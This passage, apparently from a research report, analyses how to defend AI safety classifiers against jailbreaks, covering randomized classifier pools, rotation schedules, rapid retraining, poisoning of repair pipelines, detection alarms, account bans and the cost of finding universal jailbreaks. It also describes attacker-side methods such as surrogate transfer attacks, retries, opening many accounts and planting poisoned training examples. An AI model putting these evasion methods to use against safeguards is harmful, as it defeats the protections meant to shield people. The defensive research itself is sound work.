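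An early defense for image classifiers failed even though it chose at random from many possible settings. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie et al., 2017) proposed resizing each picture by a random amount and adding a random border before classifying it. Attackers knew the method but not which of the 12,528 possible settings would be used. The paper reported that the defense was effective and dismissed an attack prepared for the whole range of settings as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then bypassed the defense with such an attack. Attackers didn't need to learn which setting was used, because one altered picture could work across many settings.

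A classifier works better as a secret key if outsiders can't train a similar one, for example because it learned from private expert labels. But 10,000 new expert labels might cost $83,000, so a company can't replace the labels every week. A probe on private activations is cheap to retrain, but every probe on the same model reads the same activations, so a new one may repeat many of the old one's mistakes.

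### What hiding a defense is worth

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what an attacker gains from knowing whether a target's owner has defended it against attack. They collected 190 image classifiers, dropped nine that didn't work with all the attack software, and ran nine attacks on the other 181. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the remaining 163 as targets. The table shows the average share of pictures the targets got wrong. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard photo collections with 10 and 1,000 categories. The defended surrogate is the one of middling robustness.

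| Photos and surrogate | Errors by undefended targets | Errors by defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended surrogate | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, defended surrogate | 32.4% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points of error, while the best from a defended one added 17.2. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, so they greatly underestimated the danger to defended models. Among defended surrogates, the more robust ones were not consistently better. Awad and colleagues also found that robust surrogates worked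 better against defended targets, but they found the same for undefended targets.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game in which each side picks a defended or an undefended model and the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. In the Nash version, neither side sees the other's choice. In the Stackelberg version, the defender chooses first and the attacker responds after seeing that choice. The difference between the two results is how much the defender loses by disclosing its choice. The targets had the following error rates under one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet.

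| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to disclose the choice should pick a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by using an undefended model some of the time, which makes the attacker's guess harder. If q is the share of the time the model is undefended, both surrogates work equally well when

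58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, disclosure doesn't raise it at all, because a defended model is the better choice whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and photo collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. With the best attack available, which a real attacker would choose, it did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and hurt by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Matching the target helps the attacker much more, raising the error rate in the example from 30.01% to 36.41%. But the attacker can usually match the target without being told, because a sensible defender defends the model most of the time.

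The rules also require a defender who discloses to commit to one model. If a company instead announced that it used the undefended model 21.5% of the time, without revealing when, it would lose nothing, because the attacker gets 36.07% with either surrogate. The measured loss therefore comes from revealing which model was drawn. That publishing the policy does no harm fits Kerckhoffs's principle.

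This result covers only image classifiers and a single fact about them. Knowing a text classifier's base model or training data could help an attacker much more. There is also a theoretical reason to keep a classifier's parameters private. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, for a simplified attacker, an attack designed to work on any classifier is never as effective as one tailored to a known classifier.

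### The case for disclosure

When a company publishes how its defense works, outsiders can find mistakes that its own staff missed. Pinot and colleagues built a defense that picks one of two image classifiers at random for each picture. In their tests, it classified 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attack. Two other groups later broke it independently. One of them rebuilt the defense in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) and measured 61.1% accuracy under the older kind of attack. Under an attack better suited to random pairs, accuracy fell to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single classifier.

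The pair did worse than a single classifier on all five types of network tested. A company that adopted this defense in secret would have weakened its system, and no outsider could have warned it.

Disclosure also makes a company more accountable to the people its classifier affects. A biologist who can't get help with routine work can challenge the refusal only if the company admits that a classifier exists and explains what it blocks. Customers and regulators need to know the false refusal rate and how it was measured to judge a claim about safety. Anthropic's disclosure let outsiders know that its first prototype refused about 44% of traffic.

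A company can publish its classifier design, list of blocked content and test results while keeping secret the parameters, the private training examples and which classifier is currently running. This won't be enough for every outside tester, since Dbouk and Shanbhag needed full access to the models to find the flaw. A company can give selected testers such access under an agreement, but then fewer people will look for mistakes.

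### Drawing from a pool

Suppose a company draws one of k classifiers at random for each request, and an attacker has a good surrogate of only one of them. An attack gets past the modeled classifier with probability s and past each of the others with probability t. Here t counts every attempt, including those that fail against the modeled classifier, so it differs slightly from the transfer rate. A single attempt succeeds with probability

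s/k + (1 − 1/k) × t

The first term is the chance of drawing the modeled classifier and getting past it. The second is the chance of drawing a different one and getting past it. The table uses s = 0.8.

| Classifiers in the pool | Success if t = 0.03 | Success if t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 42% | 70% |
| 5 | 18% | 64% |
| 10 | 11% | 62% |
| 50 | 5% | 60% |

A larger pool makes knowledge of one classifier less useful to an attacker, but the attacker's success rate never falls below t, the rate at which attacks that beat one classifier also beat another. With t at 3%, close to what Shi and colleagues measured between image guards, a pool of five classifiers cuts the success rate by more than three quarters. With t at 60%, which is plausible for classifiers trained on the same public data, the attacker still succeeds at least 60% of the time, even against a pool of 50.

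These figures are for one attempt. If the attacker gets five attempts, each with a fresh draw and independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds in the better case is

1 − (1 − 0.184)⁵ = 64%

Retries therefore undo much of the protection, and they create a weakness that a single fixed classifier doesn't have. A fixed classifier gives an unchanged request the same verdict every time, so resending it gains nothing. With a random pool, a request that fools any one of the five classifiers will get through after enough retries. If the classifiers' misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.97⁴, or about 18%, of the attacker's requests fool none of them. With unlimited retries, the attacker succeeds with the other 82%, slightly more than the 80% against one fixed classifier.

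A company can reduce this problem by assigning each account one classifier for a day or by limiting accounts after several refusals. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, as in the campaign that used about 24,000 of them against Anthropic.

Under rotation, everyone faces the same classifier until the next change, so a blocked request stays blocked until then, even if the attacker resubmits it. But an attacker who has modeled the current classifier keeps the full 80% success rate for the rest of the period.

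The company could also run all five classifiers on every request and block anything that at least one flags. If t really is 3%, very few attacks would get past all five. But this takes five times as much computing as running one, and the classifiers' false refusals can add up. Running only one gives up more protection when fewer attacks transfer between classifiers.

### When a random pool beats its best member

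The main theoretical argument for randomization also comes from Pinot and colleagues. In their model, no fixed classifier is best against every attack, because once the defender adapts to one attack, the attacker does best by switching to another. They proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mix of classifiers does better in the worst case. Adding a second classifier creates new ways to attack the system, but an attack that fools just one of the two works only part of the time.

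A good mix may exist without any particular pair being one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. A random choice beats the better classifier only if

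R > |η₁ − η₂|

The best strategy is then to use each classifier half the time, which gives attacks a success rate of (η₁ + η₂ − R)/2. Suppose an attacker can fool one classifier on 50% of inputs and the other on 60%. If R is 30%, choosing at random lowers the attacker's success rate to 40%. If R is only 5%, the rate is 52.5%, so the defender does better using the first classifier alone.

The 2020 defense failed because an attacker could fool its second classifier on nearly every picture. The difference between the two classifiers was so large that almost no R could make up for it. A defender who adds weak classifiers to a pool just to make it larger makes the same mistake.

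With k classifiers that are equally easy to fool, choosing one at random can reduce the attacker's success rate to η/k at best. The pool formula gives the same limit when t is zero, so five classifiers that are each fooled 80% of the time can't reduce the attacker's success rate below 16%. Real pools fall far short of this limit. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 tests, a single classifier got 42.0% of attacked pictures right. A pool of five trained the same way from different random starting points got 45.8%, and a pool trained specifically for randomization got 47.4%. If the five were equally robust and shared no weaknesses, the pool could get up to about 88% right.

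The improvement is small, but it takes almost no extra computation at the time of use because the system still runs only one classifier per picture. Pools of four classifiers did about as well as ensembles that ran all four. Most of the gain came from retraining with a new random start, which is encouraging for defenders who rely on cheap training.

An attacker who knows the whole pool can succeed much more often than transfer rates suggest. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each got about 87% of pictures right when the attack targeted one of the others, but almost none when the attack targeted it directly. With s = 1 and t = 0.13, the pool formula predicts that attacks on a random draw would succeed 42% of the time, but an attack on all three together succeeded 85% of the time. This comparison assumes that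 both tests allowed changes of the same size, but the gap is large enough that a defender who measures t by attacking one classifier at a time will probably overestimate how well the pool protects.

### How often to rotate

A company that rotates its classifiers has to decide when to change them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyzes this kind of decision as a game and lists rotating cryptographic keys among its uses. Two players compete for control of a resource. Either can take control at any time by spending money or effort, and neither learns of the other's moves until making a move of their own. For safety classifiers, the attacker takes control by learning to get past the current classifier, and the company takes it back by deploying a new one.

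Let d be the defender's cost per move and a the attacker's, both measured in days of control. If each side moves at regular intervals from a random starting time and d is smaller than a, neither side can do better than these rates:

defender's moves per day = 1/(2a)

attacker's moves per day = d/(2a²)

With d = 1 and a = 10, the company changes classifiers every 20 days. The attacker learns a new one only every 200 days and has control 5% of the time. If the company changes them any more often, each of the attacker's moves costs more than it gains on average, so the attacker does best to stop. To deter an attacker who can see when the last change happened, the company has to change classifiers more often than every 10 days.

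Chatbot attackers can often notice a change, because requests that used to work start to fail. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues advise against a predictable schedule, because an attacker who knows it can retake control just after each change and keep it almost all the time. When the defender varied the intervals randomly and the attacker could see the last change, the defender's net benefit (the share of time in control minus the cost of taking control) was 0.13 with equal costs and 0.75 when the attacker's cost was four times the defender's.

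Low costs therefore give a defender a large advantage in this game, but d includes more than the 38 cents for training. If the company runs hundreds of thousands of harmless requests through each new classifier and pays people to attack it, its moves could cost more than the attacker's, and the attacker would then have the advantage. Van Dijk and colleagues show that when both sides move regularly, the player with the higher cost per move ends up with a net benefit of zero.

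The game also assumes that each move restores full control, as changing a stolen password does, but a new classifier only lowers the attacker's success rate from s to t. If s is 0.8 and t is 0.6, learning the new classifier gains the attacker only 20 percentage points. In the example with a = 10, a change every 100 days would then be enough to make relearning not worthwhile for an attacker who can't see the changes, but the old attacks would still work 60% of the time. If t were 0.03, the company would have to change the classifier about every 26 days, but each change would make the old attacks almost useless.

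Rotation helps even less against an attacker who built a surrogate from public data. The surrogate didn't depend on the deployed classifier, so replacing that classifier with another trained the same way doesn't make the surrogate outdated. Rotation mainly hurts attackers who learned from the deployed classifier's decisions, because they have to collect new decisions after each change.

A company also rarely knows what an attack costs or how often attackers have succeeded. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticizes FlipIt for relying on detailed prior knowledge of the attacker, and proposes that defenders learn when to reset from the limited feedback they get. Defenders of a safety classifier may get that feedback late if attackers practice privately on a surrogate.

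Direct evidence from language models is scarce. In 2023, *Jailbreaker in Jail* applied a moving-target defense to whole chatbots by drawing answers from several models, but those models are now obsolete and the method didn't rotate safety classifiers. None of the studies discussed above tested rotating guard models against an adaptive attacker, so they don't establish the value of t for a real pool.

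A company can estimate t for its own classifiers before a rotation by saving the attacks that got past the current classifier and running them on 50 candidate replacements. It can then look for candidates that stop most of these attacks without refusing harmless requests more often. People still need to attack the chosen replacement directly, because the old attacks can't reveal weaknesses that only the replacement has. If every candidate misses most of the same attacks, rotating faster won't help, and the company has to change the classifiers' training data.

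## Retraining after an attack is found

Besides rotating classifiers on a schedule, a company can wait until an attack gets through and then retrain the classifier to block it (premise D4). This makes the attacker's technique useless, provided the company notices the attack soon enough and retraining doesn't break something else.

### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed repairing defenses quickly as an alternative to building one that nobody can beat, because attackers had publicly broken even leading defenses within hours of release. They guarded three chat models with Llama Guard 2 and gave the defender one successful example from each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times to write variants of each example, and the team fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and ordinary harmless requests.

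Afterward, the same kinds of attack succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions that the guard model had never seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only modestly. Fine-tuning on the original examples alone left an average attack success rate of 12%, while adding the generated variants reduced it to 1.3%. But the team had prepared the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker was responding to the retrained guard model. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks around it.

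### Where the time goes

To repair a classifier, a company has to notice an attack, confirm it, label examples, retrain, check for lost accuracy and deploy the new version. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long these steps took in a largely automated system. Since April 2026, the system has updated a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model at Sangfor, a security company.

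| Step | Time per threat | Does cheap training shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Not counted | No |
| Confirm it and gather at least 30 examples | About 2 hours of human work | No |
| Generate about 4,000 labeled examples | About 5 hours | No |
| Check the examples and choose which to keep | About 3 hours | No |
| Retrain | About 6 hours on eight GPUs | Yes |
| Test, and train further if the result falls short | About 8 more hours in two of six rounds | Partly |
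| Review and release | Not counted | No |

A repair takes 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. People had to label new data in the old process, usually several times per threat, so automatic labeling probably saved more time than cheap training did. Even if training took no time, a 16-hour repair would still take 10 hours. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a less common language, in which the models that write the training examples are weak.

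Sangfor's retraining takes 48 GPU-hours, or about $96 at the $2 rate used earlier, because it restarts from the base model with all the data from previous rounds. Updating the existing classifier is much faster. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 137-million-parameter classifier that learns from one new attack prompt at a time. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the classifier reached its best result after a median of two updates, each taking 0.6 seconds. The slowest kind took 38 updates, or about 23 seconds.

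At that speed, almost all the delay comes from the other steps. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The model went offline on June 12 and returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier, after two weeks of negotiations with the US government, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Faster training would have done little to shorten those 19 days.

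### What a repair costs in labels

A company could save on labels by letting the classifier label its own training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using jailbreaks and harmless requests from ten months of 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month missed steadily more jailbreaks, with its miss rate rising from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining every week on the classifier's own verdicts cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with the false refusal rate held at 0.1%, which was as good as retraining on correct labels.

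The test was fairly easy, because 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 techniques combined with different requests, and the team assumed that attackers didn't adapt. Self-labeling also worked less well for smaller models. TinyLlama, about a third the size of the main classifier, missed 0.3% of jailbreaks after retraining on correct labels but 5.4% after retraining on its own labels, both at a false refusal rate of 1%. A smaller classifier may need more labels from people or stronger models.

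In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) measured how many labels repairs take when the classifier can't label its own data. They left Llama Guard 3 unchanged and added two small correctors, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. The correctors read the classifier's activations and reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. When new kinds of harmful request start to appear, the system raises an alarm and retrains only the correctors. It makes up to four attempts, each using 300 new labels, and uses another 300 labels to test the result.

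Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair. The median episode used 600 labels and the maximum was 1,500. When episodes could use as many labels as the data could supply, 87 ended in a repair, while the other 13 never passed the test, some after more than 3,700 labels. A repair passed if the share of harmful requests the system caught fell by no more than five percentage points from its level before the new attacks, and its false refusal rate rose by no more than five points. This standard is loose, and only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs caught more harmful requests than the old correctors did, while eight caught fewer. The median gain was 1.4 points, smaller than the margin of error in a single test.

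A language model supplied the labels in this study, so they cost little. If the biologist in the earlier example had to supply them, 600 labels would cost $5,000. In one episode, the team also fine-tuned Llama Guard itself, which took about six minutes on one GPU and cost 20 cents at the same rental rate.

### Several repairs in a row

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five chains of attacks, in which each new campaign began after the system had repaired the last one.

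| Accepted repairs | Labels for each repair | What ended the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600, 600, 900, 600 | A fraud campaign raised no alarm |
| 3 | 600, 600, 600 | A campaign about material harm raised no alarm |
| 3 | 600, 600, 600 | Repairs failed against a violence campaign |
| 2 | 900, 600 | Repairs failed against a fraud campaign |
| 0 | None accepted | Repairs failed against a campaign about stereotypes |

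When repairs fail, the system refers the problem to people, who can fine-tune the whole classifier. A campaign that raises no alarm is worse, because nobody knows a repair is needed. Fraud was one of the easiest categories on its own, with all ten campaigns detected and repaired, but it went unnoticed in the longest chain. After each repair, the system treats earlier attacks as part of normal traffic. By the time fraud appeared, attacks made up 54% of that traffic, so a new kind no longer stood out. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks, so the effect would normally be much weaker.

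The loose standard could also let the classifier get worse over time, because the result of each accepted repair becomes the standard for the next. The share of harmful requests it catches could fall by almost five points at every repair, or nearly 20 points over four, without the classifier failing a test. A company can prevent this by comparing every new version with the original classifier.

Retraining a classifier on new examples is not enough to stop some attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes patching several weaknesses that government testers had found. But one universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that attack.

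### Attacks that raise no alarm

Yang and colleagues designed their alarm to detect prompts unlike anything in the training data. It converts a prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is one of the two averages, and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. A difference counts for more if training prompts rarely differ in that way. The alarm goes off if x is farther from the nearer average than 99% of the training prompts are.

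In a test where half the prompts were attacks, the alarm caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one request in 1,000 in real traffic were a new kind of attack, there would be about 37 false alarms for every real one. Every alarm starts an update, but the team tested updates only on genuine attacks, so the study doesn't show what learning from false alarms would do.

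This alarm also depends on attacks looking unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, it did not go off for two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on them were 18.8% and 70.1%, while Sangfor's updated classifier scored about 99% on both. Ming and colleagues added an alarm based on meaning, which sends a group of unfamiliar requests to staff once it reaches 30. In practice, they find most new categories through customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

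An alarm that tracks changes in overall traffic can miss a problem confined to one type of harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports such a case in a collection of online comments, where signs of harm aimed at identity groups changed without setting off the general alarm. It proposes monitoring several signals, including specific types of harm.

Sandoval and Topcu's alarm detected all 100 campaigns when each occurred alone, but only after the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic. With the steady increase they simulated, about 420 requests from the campaign would have arrived by then. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no attack. A single careful attacker would probably never send enough requests to trigger it.

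Checking a model's answers can catch rarer attacks. Piet and colleagues tested a monitor that examines prompts after they have produced a harmful answer and checks whether the same technique works with other harmful requests. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the training data, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, while their regularly retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%. The prompts the monitor catches can be used to retrain the classifier, but by then the attacker already has at least one harmful answer.

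### Forgetting and false refusals

A classifier that trains only on a new attack may forget older ones. Sangfor avoids this by keeping examples from every round and retraining from the base model. Its classifier's F1 score on requests disguised in classical Chinese was 96.7% after the first repair and 96.2% after the sixth. Over the six repairs, scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other. However, the training set grows with every round. To slow this growth, the system keeps only 50% to 70% of each new batch, mainly examples that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about.

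Yang and colleagues instead used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters. After the updates, their classifier had an F1 of about 85% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, compared with 80% after full fine-tuning. Both methods blocked nearly all the new attacks. But a classifier that flagged everything would also have had an F1 of 80%, because two thirds of the ordinary prompts were unsafe. Full fine-tuning on attacks alone may have taught the model to block almost any prompt.

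The team also updated a single classifier on all ten attacks in turn, and after each update it blocked every test example of that attack. They didn't retest the earlier attacks after later updates, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier could still block them.

To prevent false refusals, Ming and colleagues pair harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject, such as a request for help with gambling and a request for advice on quitting. Training on these pairs cut the share of harmless gambling-related requests that the classifier wrongly flagged from 17.8% to 1.5%, and raised the share of harmful ones it caught from 42.6% to 98.9%. When the team kept only the examples that were hard for the old classifier, the false refusal rate was 8.8%. Including some easy examples helped the classifier retain what it had already learned.

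Sandoval and Topcu's single fine-tuning experiment shows why this check matters. After fine-tuning, the classifier caught 6.3 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but false refusals rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Retraining the correctors then lowered false refusals to about 3%. Sandoval and Topcu later found that the unmodified classifier with new correctors also passed on a larger test, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary. A test of 300 examples was too small to show whether it was.

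### Misleading examples in the training data

Attackers can also try to damage the classifier through the repair process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this on rapid response, which they say Anthropic uses in its production safeguards. When misleading examples made up 1% of the training data, the repaired classifier refused up to 100% of harmless requests of a type the attacker had chosen. In another version of the attack, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a signal the attacker had planted. Both versions required only 18 tampered attacks, because the system generates several training examples from each one.

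General accuracy tests might not reveal the damage. When the team targeted particular academic subjects, the classifier refused an average of 78% of harmless questions on those subjects but only 5% on others. A company would have to test many narrow subjects to notice.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a language model that screened submitted attacks, missed 10.3% of the tampered ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the others. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 tampered attacks to get 18 through, which is harder but still possible. The second was to generate training examples with a model trained to ignore hidden instructions. In the one case tested, this reduced false refusals on the targeted subject from 98% to zero. However, the tampered attacks were written by hand and did not change in response to the defenses, and the team expects attackers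 who adapt to do better.

Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, which Ming and colleagues say makes the process hard to poison. That should help, but a reviewer who checks only whether an attack is real could still be fooled, because the tampered attacks Huang and colleagues used were designed to pass that check.

Training again on stored examples keeps a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but it can make poisoning worse. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that, in software that detects network attacks, a stored example with the wrong label does harm again at every later update. Sangfor retrains from the base model each time, so it can undo a bad round completely, but only if someone notices the problem and removes the bad data.

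### When fast repair beats a stronger classifier

A stronger initial classifier reduces the number of techniques that work, while faster repair reduces how long each one keeps working. A simple estimate of the harm in a year is

harm = n × (h₁ + u × T × h)

where n is the number of successful techniques attackers find, h₁ is the harm from the first success with each, u is the number of later uses per day, T is the number of days until the repair, and h is the harm from each later use. Suppose attackers find 10 techniques a year and use each one 50 times a day, with each later use causing one unit of harm.

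| Harm from the first success | Repair in 14 days | Repair in 1 day | Repair in 14 days, but half as many techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,010 | 510 | 3,505 |
| 10,000 | 107,000 | 100,500 | 53,500 |

Fast repair is far better than halving the number of techniques when each success does little harm, but it hardly helps when the first success does most of the damage. Peng and colleagues likewise warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer can cause substantial harm.

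Even an attacker trying to cause the gravest harms may need more than one answer. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic expects the people it is most concerned about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose someone needs 50 answers spread evenly over four weeks, and the company detects the attack after three days and repairs the classifier one day later. The attacker gets about seven answers and then has to find another technique. But an attacker who expects a repair could ask the questions much faster, and could get the remaining answers with other techniques found in advance.

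Response time should be measured from the attacker's first success, but the 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor don't include the time before anyone noticed the attack. An attacker who has practiced on a surrogate may also leave no failed attempts that could alert the company. When a few answers are enough to cause the harm, a stronger initial classifier is therefore a better use of resources than cutting a one-day repair to an hour. Fast repair is the better use when each success does limited harm and the technique is likely to spread, because the company can learn from the first few cases and block most of the rest.

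## What live attempts cost and how the balance adds up

An attacker who has practiced on a surrogate still has to send the finished attack to the real system, because a surrogate only classifies requests and can't answer them. The company that runs the real system charges for access and limits how many requests each account can send. It also records what its classifier flags, so it may notice the attack and ban the account. Anthropic, for example, lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its reasons for a ban.

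### What a flagged request costs

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost of an attack as

cost = (all requests × c₀) + (flagged requests × c₁)

Sending any request has a small cost, c₀, and a request that the classifier flags has an extra cost, c₁. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that c₁ is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photos to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

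An attack that needs more requests can still use up fewer accounts if it draws fewer flags. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one attack needed 225 requests and drew 172 flags, while another needed 311 requests and drew 79 flags. If each account lasts for seven flags, the first attack uses up 25 accounts and the second uses 12.

An attacker who prepares an attack on a surrogate trained on public data raises no flags until they try it on the real system. Extraction raises flags earlier, since each blocked example the attacker collects is a flag.

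New accounts cost very little. The University of Cambridge tracks the price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Phone numbers typically cost less than 30 US cents each, according to The Jerusalem Post, though the platform may still block the account. Numbers for 25 accounts would therefore typically cost less than $7.50. Fooling an AI company that also asks for a payment card or proof of identity would cost more, but bans alone are unlikely to make an attack unaffordable.

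### The race between success and detection

Suppose each live attempt succeeds with probability t, and the company catches each failed attempt with probability d and bans the attacker. The attacker can succeed at once, or fail without getting caught and succeed on the next attempt, and so on:

t + (1 − t)(1 − d)t + (1 − t)²(1 − d)²t + …

This adds up to

P(success before capture) = t / (t + (1 − t)d)

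The table uses 33% and 2% as values of t. McKenzie and colleagues had a 33% success rate against layered safeguards they couldn't access, and 2% is within the range that Shi and colleagues measured between image guards.

| Chance of catching a failed attempt (d) | Success before capture if t = 0.02 | Success before capture if t = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 98% |
| 5% | 29% | 91% |
| 20% | 9% | 71% |
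| 50% | 4% | 50% |

With d at 5%, a surrogate that raises t from 0.02 to 0.33 increases the attacker's chance of success from 29% to 91%. Monitoring can't fully make up for that, because even if the company caught every failed attempt, this attacker would still succeed on the first try 33% of the time. Monitoring is much more effective against an attacker with a poor surrogate, where raising d from 5% to 20% cuts the success rate by about two thirds.

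A company could push d close to 1 by banning every account at its first flag, but it would also ban many honest users. At a false flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag. If the company waits for seven flags, that person's risk of a ban falls to about one in a million. This figure assumes that false flags occur at random, but people in some jobs get far more of them. A biologist with 2% of harmless requests flagged would reach seven flags after about 350 requests.

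Under the same rule, an attacker gets seven attempts. The chance that at least one works is 13% if t = 0.02 and 94% if t = 0.33.

### Where the model breaks

The formula assumes that a ban ends the attack, but an attacker can open another account. With t = 0.02 and d = 5%, one account succeeds 29% of the time and ten accounts succeed 97% of the time. Bans therefore do little unless the company can connect one account to the others. If a share L of bans exposes all of the attacker's accounts, and the attacker can otherwise keep opening new ones, the chance of success becomes

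t / (t + (1 − t) × d × L)

Connecting accounts matters as much as catching attempts, because the attacker's chance of success depends on d and L only through their product. If one ban in ten exposes the whole group, the attacker with t = 0.02 succeeds 80% of the time.

Detection can also come too late. Suppose the attacker makes 50 more attempts while the company reviews a suspicious one. With one account, t = 0.02 and d = 5%, the chance of success rises from 29% to 74%. A rate limit that allows only ten attempts during the review would reduce it to 42%. Rate limits only slow an attack, so they are most useful when someone is reviewing the flags.

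A third assumption in the formula, that attempts are independent, favors the attacker. But attempts based on one technique tend to succeed or fail together. If the attacker relied on a surrogate that gave a wrong picture of what the real classifier misses, the next ten attempts may fail for the same reason as the first.

### Pricing a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI estimated what attacks on current chatbots cost. They randomly combined publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 candidate attacks and tested them in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a candidate as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains.

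| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 candidates chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Since a real attacker may need only one, the team also estimated the cost of finding the first:

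cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Adjusting for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten separate ideas, gave a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. They also assume that the attacker drops weak candidates after a short test. Testing every candidate fully would cost $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

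Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues report a minimum cost of $14,200 per domain. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, a test of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The team is therefore 95% confident that working candidates are rarer than 3 in 1,000, the rate at which a search would cost $14,200. The minimum applies only to this kind of search, which leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. The team says those attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

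The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. They also exclude the cost of banned accounts. The first round of testing sent 60,000 harmful requests to each model, including those used to test the expert's candidates. At that round's rate of 40 requests per candidate, even an attacker who stopped at the first success would need about 640 requests for Grok and 2,200 for Gemini, before any fuller test. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged requests are plenty to alert a defender.

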